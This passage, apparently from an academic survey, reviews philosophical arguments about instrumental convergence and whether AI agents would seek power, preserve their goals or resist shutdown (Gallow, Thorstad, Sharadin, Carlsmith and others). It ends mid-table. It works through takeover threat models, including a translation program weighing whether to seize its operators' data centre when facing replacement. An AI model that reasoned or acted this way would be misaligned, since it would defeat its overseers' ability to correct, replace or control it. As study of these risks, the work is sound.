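Most of Bostrom's instrumental goals are useful because of what they let an agent do later, so a single choice is a poor test of them. Gallow therefore turns to agents that make several choices in a row. Such an agent can form a contingency plan, which specifies what it will do in every situation it might reach.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should treat its own future choices. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that as given when deciding what to do now. A "resolute" agent picks the best plan at the start and follows it, even if it later has reason to change course. An agent that can bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, will behave like a resolute one.

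Gallow uses a puzzle about paperclips to separate the two. A predictor who is never wrong has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back, and none otherwise. The agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction. If it is sophisticated, it knows that it will see no point in handing a paperclip back once it learns the prediction, so it gives up 90 to stay ignorant and expects to end up with 9 after handing one back. A resolute agent doesn't give up the 90, hands back one paperclip as planned, and expects to end up with 99.

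In simpler cases, both kinds of agent tend to keep their options open. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when it accepts one. If its desires for the prizes are random, the first prize is its favourite only 20% of the time, so the agent will wait on the first day with probability 80%. With a hundred prizes, the probability is 99%. Gallow thus agrees with Turner and colleagues that random desires usually favour a move that leaves many outcomes available over one that leaves a single outcome.

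He finds a similar bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will soon choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first change its desires in a way that will make it choose $a$. If it cares only about which of them it gets, changing its desires can't help, and gets it the wrong one if it preferred $b$. The bias remains if the agent also cares what its desires are. It then compares the world in which it changes its desires and gets $a$ with the better of two worlds in which it keeps them, one with $a$ and one with $b$. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times out of three.

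Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he doesn't claim that agents are biased toward it in every decision. He accepts that this bias might lead an agent to resist being shut down by people who want to change its desires. But an agent that wants to keep its desires needn't want to survive. Its desires can be about what happens after its death, and in Gallow's terms, an agent that dies hasn't changed its desires.

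Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even this part of the list. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. This is persuasive when a goal fades, but less so in Gallow's case, where the agent deliberately changes its desires. When it makes that choice, it still has its old goal and can foresee that the change will make the goal harder to achieve.

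### Why Gallow doesn't call this power-seeking

Gallow thinks an agent can like to keep its options open without seeking power. His main example is a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round that kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, while many begin with a round of roulette, so all else equal, an agent with random desires will probably play.

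The effect is large even in a short version of the game. Suppose there are at most three rounds, and we draw the value of each possible ending independently from the same bell curve. The safe option is then best only about 30% of the time, and the agent risks its life otherwise. The bias favours moves that might lead to more choices later, and some of these moves are very dangerous.

The example leaves out the main reason to expect an agent to protect itself. In the game, the agent makes no further choices after it takes the safe option. In ordinary life, an agent that avoids danger can go on to do many other things. If we added those later choices to the game, the bias towards having more choices would give the agent a reason to stay alive. A defender of Bostrom can therefore accept the example and reply that few real decisions are like it. Gallow would probably say that this supports his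 point, because he thinks we can't tell whether an agent will protect itself until we know the details of its situation.

He makes a similar point about eliminating people. People might threaten the agent's survival, so the agent could have more choices without them. But other thinking agents also create choices for it by making offers, asking questions and obstructing it, so a future without people might contain fewer choices.

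The number of choices an agent makes isn't quite what matters to someone worried about power. An agent that has to answer a thousand letters a day makes many choices but may have little influence over anything important, while an agent that rules an empty planet may make fewer choices and get much more of what it wants from each. Gallow is right that a bias towards making more choices isn't a bias towards power. For the same reason, the fact that power might leave an agent with fewer decisions to make doesn't show that power is unattractive.

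### Objections from readers of the draft

Gallow posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on an online forum before publishing his paper in April 2024. Several readers thought he had asked the wrong question. One of them pointed out that Gallow compares complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Any two complete plans could be evenly matched even if nearly all the best plans start with improving one's technology.

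A simple case shows that this is possible. Suppose an agent has ten moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. An ordinary move turns the dial one notch left or right. The agent can instead use its first move to fit a better motor, and then each of the other nine moves turns the dial ten notches. Half of all agents want the dial as far right as possible, and half want it as far left as possible. For any two plans that leave the dial in different places, half of the agents prefer one and half prefer the other. Yet every agent should begin by fitting the motor, because it can then turn the dial 90 notches in its preferred direction instead of 10.

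Gallow replied that two biases would oppose each other in the reader's more complicated example. The agent would be more likely to improve its technology if this gave it more choices later, because more plans would then begin that way, but less likely if the results were harder to predict. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that most agents would still want better technology even if we removed both biases, by making the world fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of choices either way.

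The dial example fits that description, but its result depends entirely on how we distribute desires, not just "a little" as the reader conceded. An agent that wants the dial as far to the right as possible prefers 90 to 10 for the same reason that it prefers 10 to 0. Gallow's third condition rules out such patterns. Suppose we follow him and draw a separate value for each complete plan, as though the agent cared about every turn of the dial along the way. Of these plans, 512 start with the motor, 512 with an ordinary turn to the left, and 512 with an ordinary turn to the right. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, so the agent fits the motor with probability 1/3, the same as if it picked its first move at random.

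Other readers objected to the third condition. They expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly, so learning how much it likes one world should help us guess how much it likes similar ones. They are surely right about most goals we can describe. For example, an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will like a world with a million and one at least as much.

When a different reader doubted that Gallow's model matched reality, Gallow replied that he had tried to be charitable to Bostrom by choosing the most natural way of spreading probability over desires, and that anyone who disliked that choice should propose another. This is a reasonable demand, but the assumption that similar worlds have similar values partly meets it. That assumption is weaker than assuming that an agent wants power or anything else in particular.

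The objection doesn't guarantee that agents will want better technology. Someone who wants the dial at exactly 4, for example, should not fit the motor, because it can stop the dial only at odd multiples of ten. How many agents would fit the motor depends on how many want to turn the dial a long way and how many want to stop it somewhere nearby. The objection shows that Gallow's even odds don't settle the matter, but he can still reply, with good reason, that the answer depends on what agents want.

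The reader who doubted that the model matched reality had first suggested that the biases Gallow found were themselves bad news. An agent that likes predictability would want to remove other agents, and an agent that likes having choices would want to survive and gather resources. Gallow replied with the paper's points about unpredictable resistance and Russian roulette. He added that even if the reader were right, this would show only that the probability of an act was greater than $1/n$, which could still be very small. That is true of one plan among many, but less clearly of a whole class of plans. If a thousand different plans all lead to a takeover, each plan can be very unlikely without a takeover being very unlikely.

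Tarsney reaches a more favourable verdict on instrumental convergence partly because he compares situations, and an agent can do many different things in a situation. An agent that moves from a small budget to a large one can still choose to build whatever suits its desires, so every agent with any preferences does better. In Gallow's one-off choices, the agent has no later decision in which to use what it has gained. The two results are compatible because even odds between any two acts don't imply even odds between having many options and having few.

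### From a useful thing to a catastrophic one

Gallow's billionaire is put off mainly by the time and the risk. Thorstad gives an example where neither is a problem. He has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he compromises on these from time to time, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great deal of money.

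He uses the example to explain why the value claim, which he calls Goal Realization, falls well short of establishing the pursuit claim, which he calls Goal Pursuit. An agent usually has several goals and won't always advance one at the expense of the others. If the stolen money were worth 10 to Thorstad's other projects and the harm to other people counted for 500 against the robbery, robbing the bank would leave him 490 worse off by his own standards. The money would still be useful to him if he got it honestly.

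The example also works when agents are described by their utility functions, though someone might object that it then adds nothing new, because a utility function already includes everything the agent cares about. More money would raise Thorstad's expected utility if everything else stayed the same, but robbing a bank would lower it, because other things would change too. His scruples are one of the drawbacks that "other things equal" leaves out, and being better at robbing banks wouldn't remove them.

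The pi agent cares only about digits, so it has no scruples and Thorstad's example does not apply to it. It would consider only how hard and how risky the robbery would be. The dispute therefore depends on whether real AI agents will resemble the pi agent or a person with many concerns. Thorstad expects training to give capable systems a good deal of moral understanding, and he doubts that their goals will go wrong badly enough to make them indifferent to human beings.

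The next step in Thorstad's chain is one of degree, to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Robbing a bank takes far more willingness to hurt people than earning a salary does, but a bank robber would still be nowhere near controlling the world. Thorstad thinks that a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs an equally strong argument, and that evidence for the weaker claims doesn't provide one.

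He says a defender must show that AI agents would be "so utterly unconcerned with the consequences" that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power. This requirement is slightly too strong. An agent could care about people to some extent and still sacrifice them for something it cared about more, just as people who dislike animal suffering often eat meat. A defender needs to show that the agent's gain from power would outweigh any concern it had for people.

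Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be stronger than Carlsmith's argument requires. His fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways, not that a wide range of agents would. If a thousand systems each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to take over, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Thorstad could answer that the chances wouldn't be independent, since many systems might be copies of the same few models, and that one system among a thousand would have trouble defeating the rest. But his own examples can't rule out a rare exception.

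A catastrophe could also happen without any single agent seeking a catastrophic amount of power. Many agents could each take a modest amount, as companies and states sometimes do, until people had little left. Predicting this outcome would require an argument about how the agents' gains add up.

Thorstad sees his paper as a natural extension of Gallow's. Many writers hoped to show that AI agents would be dangerous while assuming very little about what those agents are like. Thorstad thinks Gallow's work casts doubt on this hope, because random desires make so few things convergent. In his view, predicting harmful power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about how people build AI systems, how the systems learn and what environments they train in. This criticism leaves open whether the right assumptions, once stated and defended, would support the conclusion that AI agents are dangerous.

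### What people would lose

Bales argues that we need to know what it would mean for people to lose power before we can judge how likely an AI takeover is. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

People could lose power to AI systems without losing the ability to feed or defend themselves. If an AI system took over the town's planning decisions, the townspeople would lose control of the plot, but they might keep their homes, their incomes and their vote on everything else. If AI systems made nearly all the important economic decisions in a country, its citizens might have much less influence than before and still live well. People might also keep all the abilities they have now and lose only their position as the most powerful agents on Earth.

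Thorstad notes that Turner and colleagues' definition of power matches none of Bales's three notions. Anyone who argues from their theorems to humanity's disempowerment therefore changes the meaning of "power" and has to defend that change.

The milder kinds of disempowerment could lead to the worst kind. People who live comfortably after handing over their economy may be unable to take it back if the systems running it begin to treat them badly. This is a reason to worry about losing influence even when nothing terrible follows at once. But the claim that mild disempowerment could lead to worse needs its own evidence about how far people could still resist and what goals the systems in charge would have.

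## What it means for power to promote a goal

In most of the disputes so far, both sides take for granted that power would be useful to have and disagree about whether it is worth seeking. Ngo and Bales, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, define instrumental convergence as the claim that goals such as survival and resource acquisition are "instrumentally useful for achieving almost any final goal". But the value claim can be nearly trivial or plainly false, depending on what we mean by "power" and what we compare having it with.

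### Compared with what?

Sharadin starts from "promotionalism", his name for the view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. He thinks almost everyone accepts this view. He then reconstructs Bostrom's argument by adding the premise that acting to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are. It follows that almost any such agent has a reason to acquire those resources. The argument is valid, so for anyone who accepts promotionalism, its soundness depends on what "promotes" means.

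A natural answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. For an act $\varphi$ and a goal $G$, that means

$$P(G\mid \varphi)>B$$

where $B$ is a baseline, the probability that the act has to beat. Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say what the baseline should be.

Suppose the translation program's goal is for a client to have a good translation by Friday. If it carries on with its present processors, the chance of achieving this goal is 0.8. If it first asks its operators for more processors, the chance is 0.7, because it loses a day and they may refuse. If it does nothing, the chance is 0.1, since somebody else might do the job. Before the program decides, it is 50% likely to carry on, 30% likely to ask and 20% likely to do nothing, so the overall chance of achieving the goal is 0.63.

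| Baseline | Probability to beat | Does asking for processors (0.7) promote the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.1 | Yes |
| The status quo, just before the program decides | 0.63 | Yes |
| The best alternative | 0.8 | No |

The request has the same consequences in every row. So if we say only that getting more processors "promotes the program's goal", we leave out what makes the claim true or false.

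Sharadin uses a job applicant called Artie to show that the simpler baselines give wrong answers. In the first version of the story, Artie will get a job at Princeton if he does nothing more, but will lose it if he even follows up on his application. If the baseline is his chance of getting the job when he does nothing, then doing nothing can't improve on it, so it doesn't count as promoting his goal even though it guarantees him the job.

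The philosopher Stephen Finlay has suggested judging whether an act promotes a goal by comparing it with not performing the act. Suppose an email to either the department's chair or the dean would get Artie the job he wants, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair then makes no difference to his chances, so on Finlay's proposal it doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

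Using the status quo as the baseline works no better. Artie, who now has the job, wants tenure. His chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so before he settles on a plan his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so by this standard it works against his goal. That is absurd, because if he doesn't publish regularly, his only other option is not to publish at all.

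The same problem arises with the translation program. If it had been 90% likely to carry on and 5% likely to take each of the other options, the status quo baseline would have been 0.76, and asking for processors would have counted as hindering its goal. Whether a request is useful shouldn't depend on how likely the program already was to behave sensibly.

### "Rather than"

Sharadin's solution, which he developed earlier with a colleague, Dellsén, is to state the comparison every time. No act simply promotes a goal. An act $\varphi$, rather than some other act $\psi$, promotes it if

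$$P(G\mid \varphi)>P(G\mid \psi)$$

Asking for processors promotes the program's goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with carrying on. Likewise, the program has an instrumental reason to ask rather than do nothing, but none to ask rather than carry on.

Sharadin thinks this makes Bostrom's conclusion much less frightening, and he gives the example of a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This sounds alarming if the alternative is left out, but Brett is dangerous only if he is likely to have to choose between those two options.

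Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. This is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options, and we could prevent that by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. Sharadin's point is that a basic income shouldn't be able to remove the kind of risk Bostrom describes. He isn't proposing it as a safety policy.

A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be more worrying, but Sharadin argues that many goals don't give an agent such a reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. If someone wants to be middle class, getting very rich would defeat the purpose.

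The gum example is more convincing about getting money than about having it. Having a million dollars would help if the store had just doubled its prices, and on the probabilistic account any increase in the chance of success counts as promotion, however small. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on small gains in reliability like this one. But first setting out to make a million dollars wouldn't help anyone buy gum right now. Sharadin adds in a footnote that reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak even where they exist, so other reasons could easily outweigh them.

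Even comparing extreme with moderate resources isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. A program might have reason to seize a data centre rather than a single server, but more reason to leave both alone and finish the contract. To predict its choice, we have to compare each act with the best alternative, the comparison that defines all-things-considered benefit.

A defender of Bostrom could therefore accept everything Sharadin says about promotion and still claim that, for most very capable agents, taking everything within reach is better than any alternative. Sharadin would answer that nobody can show this without making assumptions about what the agents want, which Bostrom's argument was supposed to avoid. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power comes closest to showing it, but it predicts that most agents will take such power only if getting it doesn't require them to sacrifice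 too much.

### Promotion as a closer fit

Sharadin also considers a non-probabilistic account, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99% of them matches her goal more closely than one in which she has counted half. Counting each grain therefore promotes her goal, whether or not she finishes.

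Supporters of this account like how it handles impossible goals. For example, nobody can achieve the goal of achieving nothing, because that would itself be an achievement. No act can make success more likely, but a person with this goal still seems to get closer to it by failing at everything else.

If promoting a goal means bringing the world closer to matching it, resources rarely promote anything. When Sharadin has a million dollars and gets one more, the world is no closer to one in which he has bought gum. He argues that the same is true of extreme resources, unless the goal itself involves having them.

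This seems too strict for instrumental reasons in general. Sia has an obvious reason to buy a notebook, although buying one isn't counting sand. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, partly to cover acts that only make success more likely. But then we need a baseline again, and the fit account adds little to his case against Bostrom.

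### Goals that are never finished

Getting gum is an easy goal, while Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals like calculating pi. Sharadin's first reply to this difference is that even if extreme resources promote open-ended goals, the argument applies to superintelligent agents in general only if most of them have such goals. He thinks Bostrom hasn't shown that they do.

His other reply is that having resources is different from pursuing them, as in Gallow's billionaire example. This applies to the pi agent too. Pursuing extreme resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in more devastating ways, so trying to get more may be worse than trying for somewhat less.

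The probabilistic formula doesn't quite work for the pi agent. If its goal is to calculate all the digits, the probability of success is zero whatever it does, and no act promotes the goal rather than any other. We can repair this by comparing expected utilities, measured here by how many digits the agent expects to calculate:

$$EU(\varphi)>EU(\psi)$$

The repair helps Bostrom a little, because extra resources can now count as promoting the goal even though the agent will never finish. But it doesn't answer Sharadin's main point, since we still have to say what $\psi$ is.

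### Three meanings of "power"

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, ask what "power" has to mean if almost every agent is to have a reason to seek it. They distinguish three notions:

- Resource control power is command over things and people that matter to humanity. The president of the United States has a great deal of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons wouldn't count, however useful it was to the agent, because it wouldn't decide humanity's fate.
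- Goal robust power means being well placed to achieve a particular goal in varying circumstances. Suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one can afford a taxi if it breaks down. That person has more power in this sense.
- Goal agnostic power means being well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals. It is useful to an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants, and it depends on which goals the observer considers likely.

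An agent can have one of these kinds of power without the others. The presidency gives someone enormous control over resources, but it would get in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. It therefore gives only moderate goal agnostic power, and how much goal robust power it gives depends on what the president wants. Levinstein and Rushing observe that nearly everyone would take an easy $10 million, but many people would avoid becoming president.

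Money isn't always worth much effort either. They imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving important theorems. She needs to stay alive and have enough money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million, since it would protect her contemplative life against all sorts of misfortune. But she may well refuse to spend a large part of her life getting rich, because that would leave her less time to prove theorems.

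The example resembles Carlsmith's cheque for a billion dollars, but Levinstein and Rushing use it to make a point about the meaning of "power". The mathematician has good reason to make her plans robust. This gives her a reason to want some money, but it doesn't give her a reason to want as much control over resources as she could get.

### Where the meaning changes

Levinstein and Rushing think the argument for catastrophe trades on this ambiguity. A simple version shows where the word can change its meaning:

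1. Almost whatever an agent wants, power will help it succeed.
2. So capable AI agents will seek power.
3. If AI agents gain enough power, people will lose control of their future.
4. So capable AI agents will tend to take control of the future away from people.

The first step is most plausible if "power" means goal robust power, because an agent nearly always does better if its plans can survive surprises. But in the third step, "power" means control over resources. If the translation program learns to recover from crashes, its plans become more robust, but nobody else loses anything. The conclusion follows only if robust plans require control over resources that people need.

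If "power" meant resource control throughout the argument, the third step would be fine, but the first would need much more support, since there are many goals that being president doesn't help with. A goal-agnostic definition of power can make the change in meaning harder to notice. Turner and colleagues' measure is goal-agnostic because it averages an agent's success over many possible goals. This average may help observers guess what an agent will do when they don't know its goals, but the agent has no reason to care about goals that aren't its own.

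*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that even if staying switched on is useful for many goals, we need further assumptions to conclude that shutting AI agents down will be catastrophically difficult. One of these assumptions concerns how an agent balances survival against its other goals when they conflict.

Levinstein and Rushing expect a capable planner to work backwards from its goal and pursue only what the plan needs. They suggest that the pi agent, usually pictured capturing chip factories, might instead look after an economy that can keep making and improving chips. Or it might engineer hardy microbes that calculate pi and seed the galaxy with them, since these would survive disasters that a single vast computer might not.

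These alternatives could still be dangerous to people. An agent that depends on an economy for the next million years could want a lot of influence over the people who run it, and its microbes might use up planets that people wanted. Other agents also often cause surprises, so controlling them can help make a plan robust.

Levinstein and Rushing accept that a robust plan could involve taking over the world if people threatened the agent's survival or needed a material that the agent also needed in large quantities. They conclude that we should be agnostic about whether AI agents will seek dangerous amounts of control over resources until we know more about the agents' goals and how they could robustly achieve them. They still put the probability that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

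### Useful by definition

Defining "power" so that it always helps would avoid these difficulties, but Gallow's objection about cost-free birthday candles applies to that definition. He adds that power in this sense depends on the agent's ends, which determine which abilities are effective and what counts as a drawback. So if we don't know what an agent wants, we don't know what its power would look like. We also have no reason to think that the agent could gain such power only at humanity's expense.

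Tarsney quotes this complaint and defends his two simplest results against it. In these results, one situation ranks above another when it offers all the same lotteries and more. He notes that his definitions, unlike Gallow's, don't depend on the agent's particular ends. He grants that the results are elementary but thinks they are still informative, partly because they show when an agent would take a risk to gain power.

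Take the agent that could get an expected utility of 0.625 from a small budget and 0.85 from a large one. Suppose it can give up the small budget and try for the large one, but with probability $p$ it ends up with the car park, which it values at 0. It should try if

$$(1-p)\times 0.85>0.625$$

that is, if $p$ is less than about 0.26. Most agents wouldn't accept a one-in-four chance of their worst outcome to get a birthday candle, even one with no drawbacks.

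Tarsney compares his results to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value. Information is almost never completely free, but the theorem implies, for instance, that if an agent that maximises expected utility turns down information, there must be some drawback that the theorem leaves out.

This is a good defence of simple results, because we can learn something new from a theorem even when it follows quickly from its definitions. But Gallow's complaint is still a problem for anyone who wants to apply conclusions about power in Tarsney's sense to money or servers, because they need to know whether these things help an agent bring about whatever it likes.

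### Present goals and later ones

All these comparisons also assume we know which goals to judge by. Tarsney makes the standard assumption that an agent is certain its utilities won't change. If they can change, an act might promote the goal an agent has now and hinder the one it will have next year.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that an agent that changes its own goals needn't be making an instrumental mistake. The argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends one has, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is about means-rationality only. If the pi agent rewrites itself so that it wants only to count sand, we might think it was foolish to give up pi, but we would be criticizing its ends. The argument is compatible with the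 value claim, since an agent that keeps a goal is usually more likely to achieve it.

The pi agent still wants digits at the moment when it decides to rewrite itself, but whether this matters depends on how it evaluates its future. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ the agent's present values, and $V_t$ the values it will have at time $t$. It could maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

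$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent that wants to calculate digits could rewrite itself to pursue a goal that requires sand. Rewriting itself would be very bad by its present values, because nobody would calculate the digits, but may be an excellent plan by the values it will have afterwards, if there is plenty of sand. Gallow's result that random desires favour keeping one's desires assumes that the agent judges by its present values. This settles which values to use, but it is a substantive assumption about how an agent chooses, and Southan and his colleagues can reply that means-rationality alone doesn't require it.

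In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader argued that developers will probably build AI systems that judge the future by their present values. The reader said that people roughly do this, that current systems seem to do it a bit, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but replied that it would be a separate reason to expect agents to preserve their goals, and that the paper rejects only the argument from instrumental rationality.

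Another reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* suspected that the dispute was about words. This reader said that the entities to fear want something in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and that this is what it means to have a final goal. The reader has a point, since we might doubt that an agent that would casually swap pi for sand ever fully had pi as a goal. But if goal preservation is part of what we mean by "goal", we still have to find out whether any AI system has such goals.

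How useful power is to an agent also depends on whether the agent judges by its present or later goals. If it judges by later goals and doesn't know what they will be, it is as ignorant of them as an outside observer. The agent itself then has a reason to want goal-agnostic power, such as savings it could spend on almost anything. But if it can choose its later goals, it can make itself want something it already has, and then it needs no more power.

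## When an advantage is worth pursuing

An agent can be sure that power would serve its goals and still do better to leave it alone, because the attempt may fail and the agent has other things it could do. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. Seeking power is then the agent's best course only if

$$p\,V_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,V_{\text{failure}}-c\;>\;V_{\text{alternative}}$$

The three values measure how good each result is by the agent's own goals, and $V_{\text{alternative}}$ is the value of the best thing it could do instead. The term $c$ covers whatever the agent gives up or dislikes along the way, whether or not the attempt works.

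As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the translation program could try to seize its operators' data centre. Success is worth 0.95 to it, failure 0.2, and the price is 0.01. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above

$$\frac{V_{\text{alternative}}+c-V_{\text{failure}}}{V_{\text{success}}-V_{\text{failure}}}$$

This break-even chance is about 95% if the program can otherwise expect to go on translating undisturbed, which is worth 0.9 to it. It falls to about 15% if the program's operators are about to replace it with a worse system, because leaving the data centre alone is then worth only 0.3.

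Controlling the data centre would be an advantage in both cases, since 0.95 is more than 0.9 and more than 0.3. But the undisturbed program could gain 0.05 and lose 0.7, while the program facing replacement could gain 0.65 and lose 0.1. The gain also limits how much value is worth giving up to make the attempt, so even if success were certain, the undisturbed program should refuse any attempt that requires giving up more than 0.05.

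So anyone who argues from the value claim to the pursuit claim has to say something about every term in the inequality. Seeking power is likely to be an agent's best course when:

- its goals reach far enough into the future for it to get power and then use it;
- its gains don't level off once it has a moderate amount;
- the attempt uses up little that it values;
- the attempt is likely to succeed, or failing is not much worse than not trying;
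- its alternatives, such as trade or simply doing its task, are much worse;
- it has no strong objection to the means.

An agent needn't meet all of these conditions fully. A large enough gain can make up for a high price or poor odds.

### Random goals with a price attached

We can use the same test to see how much of the case for instrumental convergence survives when options have a price. Suppose one path leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among $k$ different outcomes. As a second illustration, draw the utility of each outcome independently and evenly from 0 to 1. As with Gallow's prizes, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the path with the choice is better with probability

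$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If taking the path with the choice also costs the agent $c$, the probability falls to

$$(1-c)-\frac{1-c^{\,k+1}}{k+1}$$

| Outcomes to choose from | No price | Price 0.1 | Price 0.2 | Price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 57% | 47% | 29% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | 89% | 79% | 59% |

With two outcomes to choose from, the majority disappears when gaining that choice means a loss of about 0.17, and with nine it disappears at about 0.4. No number of options can preserve it at a loss above 0.5, because the best any agent can get is 1 and half of all agents value the single outcome at more than 0.5. Still, a loss of 0.4 is large, two fifths of the distance between the worst possible outcome and the best, so an agent that could greatly widen its options would often have reason to accept some loss to do so.

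Tarsney would most like to know how often an agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and would suffer badly from failing. He leaves this open, but the same assumptions give a simple answer. If failure leaves the agent with an outcome worth 0, it prefers to try with probability

$$p\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

because an evenly drawn utility is below any number $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $x$. With nine outcomes to choose from and an even chance of success, 45% of agents would try. If failure merely returns the agent to the single outcome it would have had anyway, 90% would try, however small the chance of success. An agent that loses nothing by failing doesn't need good odds.

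These percentages depend on drawing utilities evenly, which Tarsney mentions only as an example. He thinks the hard part is finding well-justified assumptions about what agents will want and what they would risk by seeking power over people.

### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith's 2021 report set aside most of the terms in the inequality with the phrase "other things equal". In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he addresses them by asking when an AI system would rationally try to take over the world. He thinks the same questions apply to smaller steps, such as interfering with a shutdown, which offer less gain but may also be easier and safer for the system.

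Some of his requirements concern how the system works. It has to be able to plan, its plans have to drive its behaviour in the case at hand, and it has to stick to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider a takeover. Someone fetching coffee never thinks of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if it came up, because it is bad by his own standards. A sociopath might never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, but he would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him, so he is harmless only as long as it doesn't.

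The system must also have at least one goal that concerns what happens in the world and extends far enough into the future for power to be useful. Even then, the system will try to take over only if it prefers its best takeover plan to what Carlsmith calls the "best benign alternative". He divides this comparison into five factors, which correspond roughly to the terms of the inequality.

| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | Term |
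|---|---|---|
| Non-takeover satisfaction | How much the system values the best benign alternative | $V_{\text{alternative}}$ |
| Ambition | How much it values the situation after a successful takeover | $V_{\text{success}}$ |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | part of $c$ |
| Success probability | Its estimate of the chance that its plan works | $p$ |
| Failed-takeover aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | $V_{\text{failure}}$ |

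Carlsmith admits that it is "somewhat janky" to separate the end of a takeover from the path to it. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), a revised version of the framework, adds that hard work and stress might put off a human thief, although we wouldn't normally call these inhibitions. Both count toward $c$.

He then uses the five factors to restate the argument he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. People will build AI systems that plan and that care about outcomes, because such systems make good assistants. Some will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and in many different ways. Most of these will see at least some value in having taken over. They will choose to do it because at least one of the many routes will be one that their inhibitions don't rule out, and success is so likely that they needn't worry about failing.

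In terms of the inequality, this argument sets $p$ close to 1 and $c$ close to 0, which leaves

$$V_{\text{success}}>V_{\text{alternative}}$$

If taking over the world has no downside for an agent, even a tiny advantage is enough to justify it. Bostrom's example of an agent that takes over the world to check and recheck that it has made a single paperclip makes sense only under this assumption, and Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how "free" a takeover Bostrom has in mind. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the agent shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the plan would look much less appealing. Carlsmith makes the same point about the idea that you "can't fetch the coffee if you're not god emperor".

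The argument relies very heavily on the premise that takeover is easy. Carlsmith suspects that many people dismiss worries about AI takeover because they doubt this premise, and that they would be much more worried if they accepted it. In a reply to a commenter, he says he doesn't know of a clean argument for expecting harmful power-seeking from weaker systems, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. In the same reply, he calls the discussion of instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report, although the report did discuss controlling an AI system's options and incentives.

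### How far a goal reaches and how much it can use

An agent that must deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Carlsmith expects most takeover plans to need a lot of patience, though a faster agent would need less. He considers this need for patience a weak point in the classic argument, which often assumes that an agent will care about the whole future of the universe. An agent helping a company grow over the next five years must plan ahead, but not nearly that far.

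How much an agent gains from more resources also depends on how quickly their value to it levels off. Suppose an agent can either obtain 1% of the world's resources peacefully or gamble on taking everything, ending up with nothing if it fails. If we ignore every other downside of the gamble, it breaks even when the chance of success equals the agent's value for 1% divided by its value for 100%. This break-even chance differs greatly across three invented ways of valuing a share $r$.

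| Value of a share $r$ | Value of 1% | Value of 100% | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.01 | 1 | 1% |
| $\sqrt{r}$ | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
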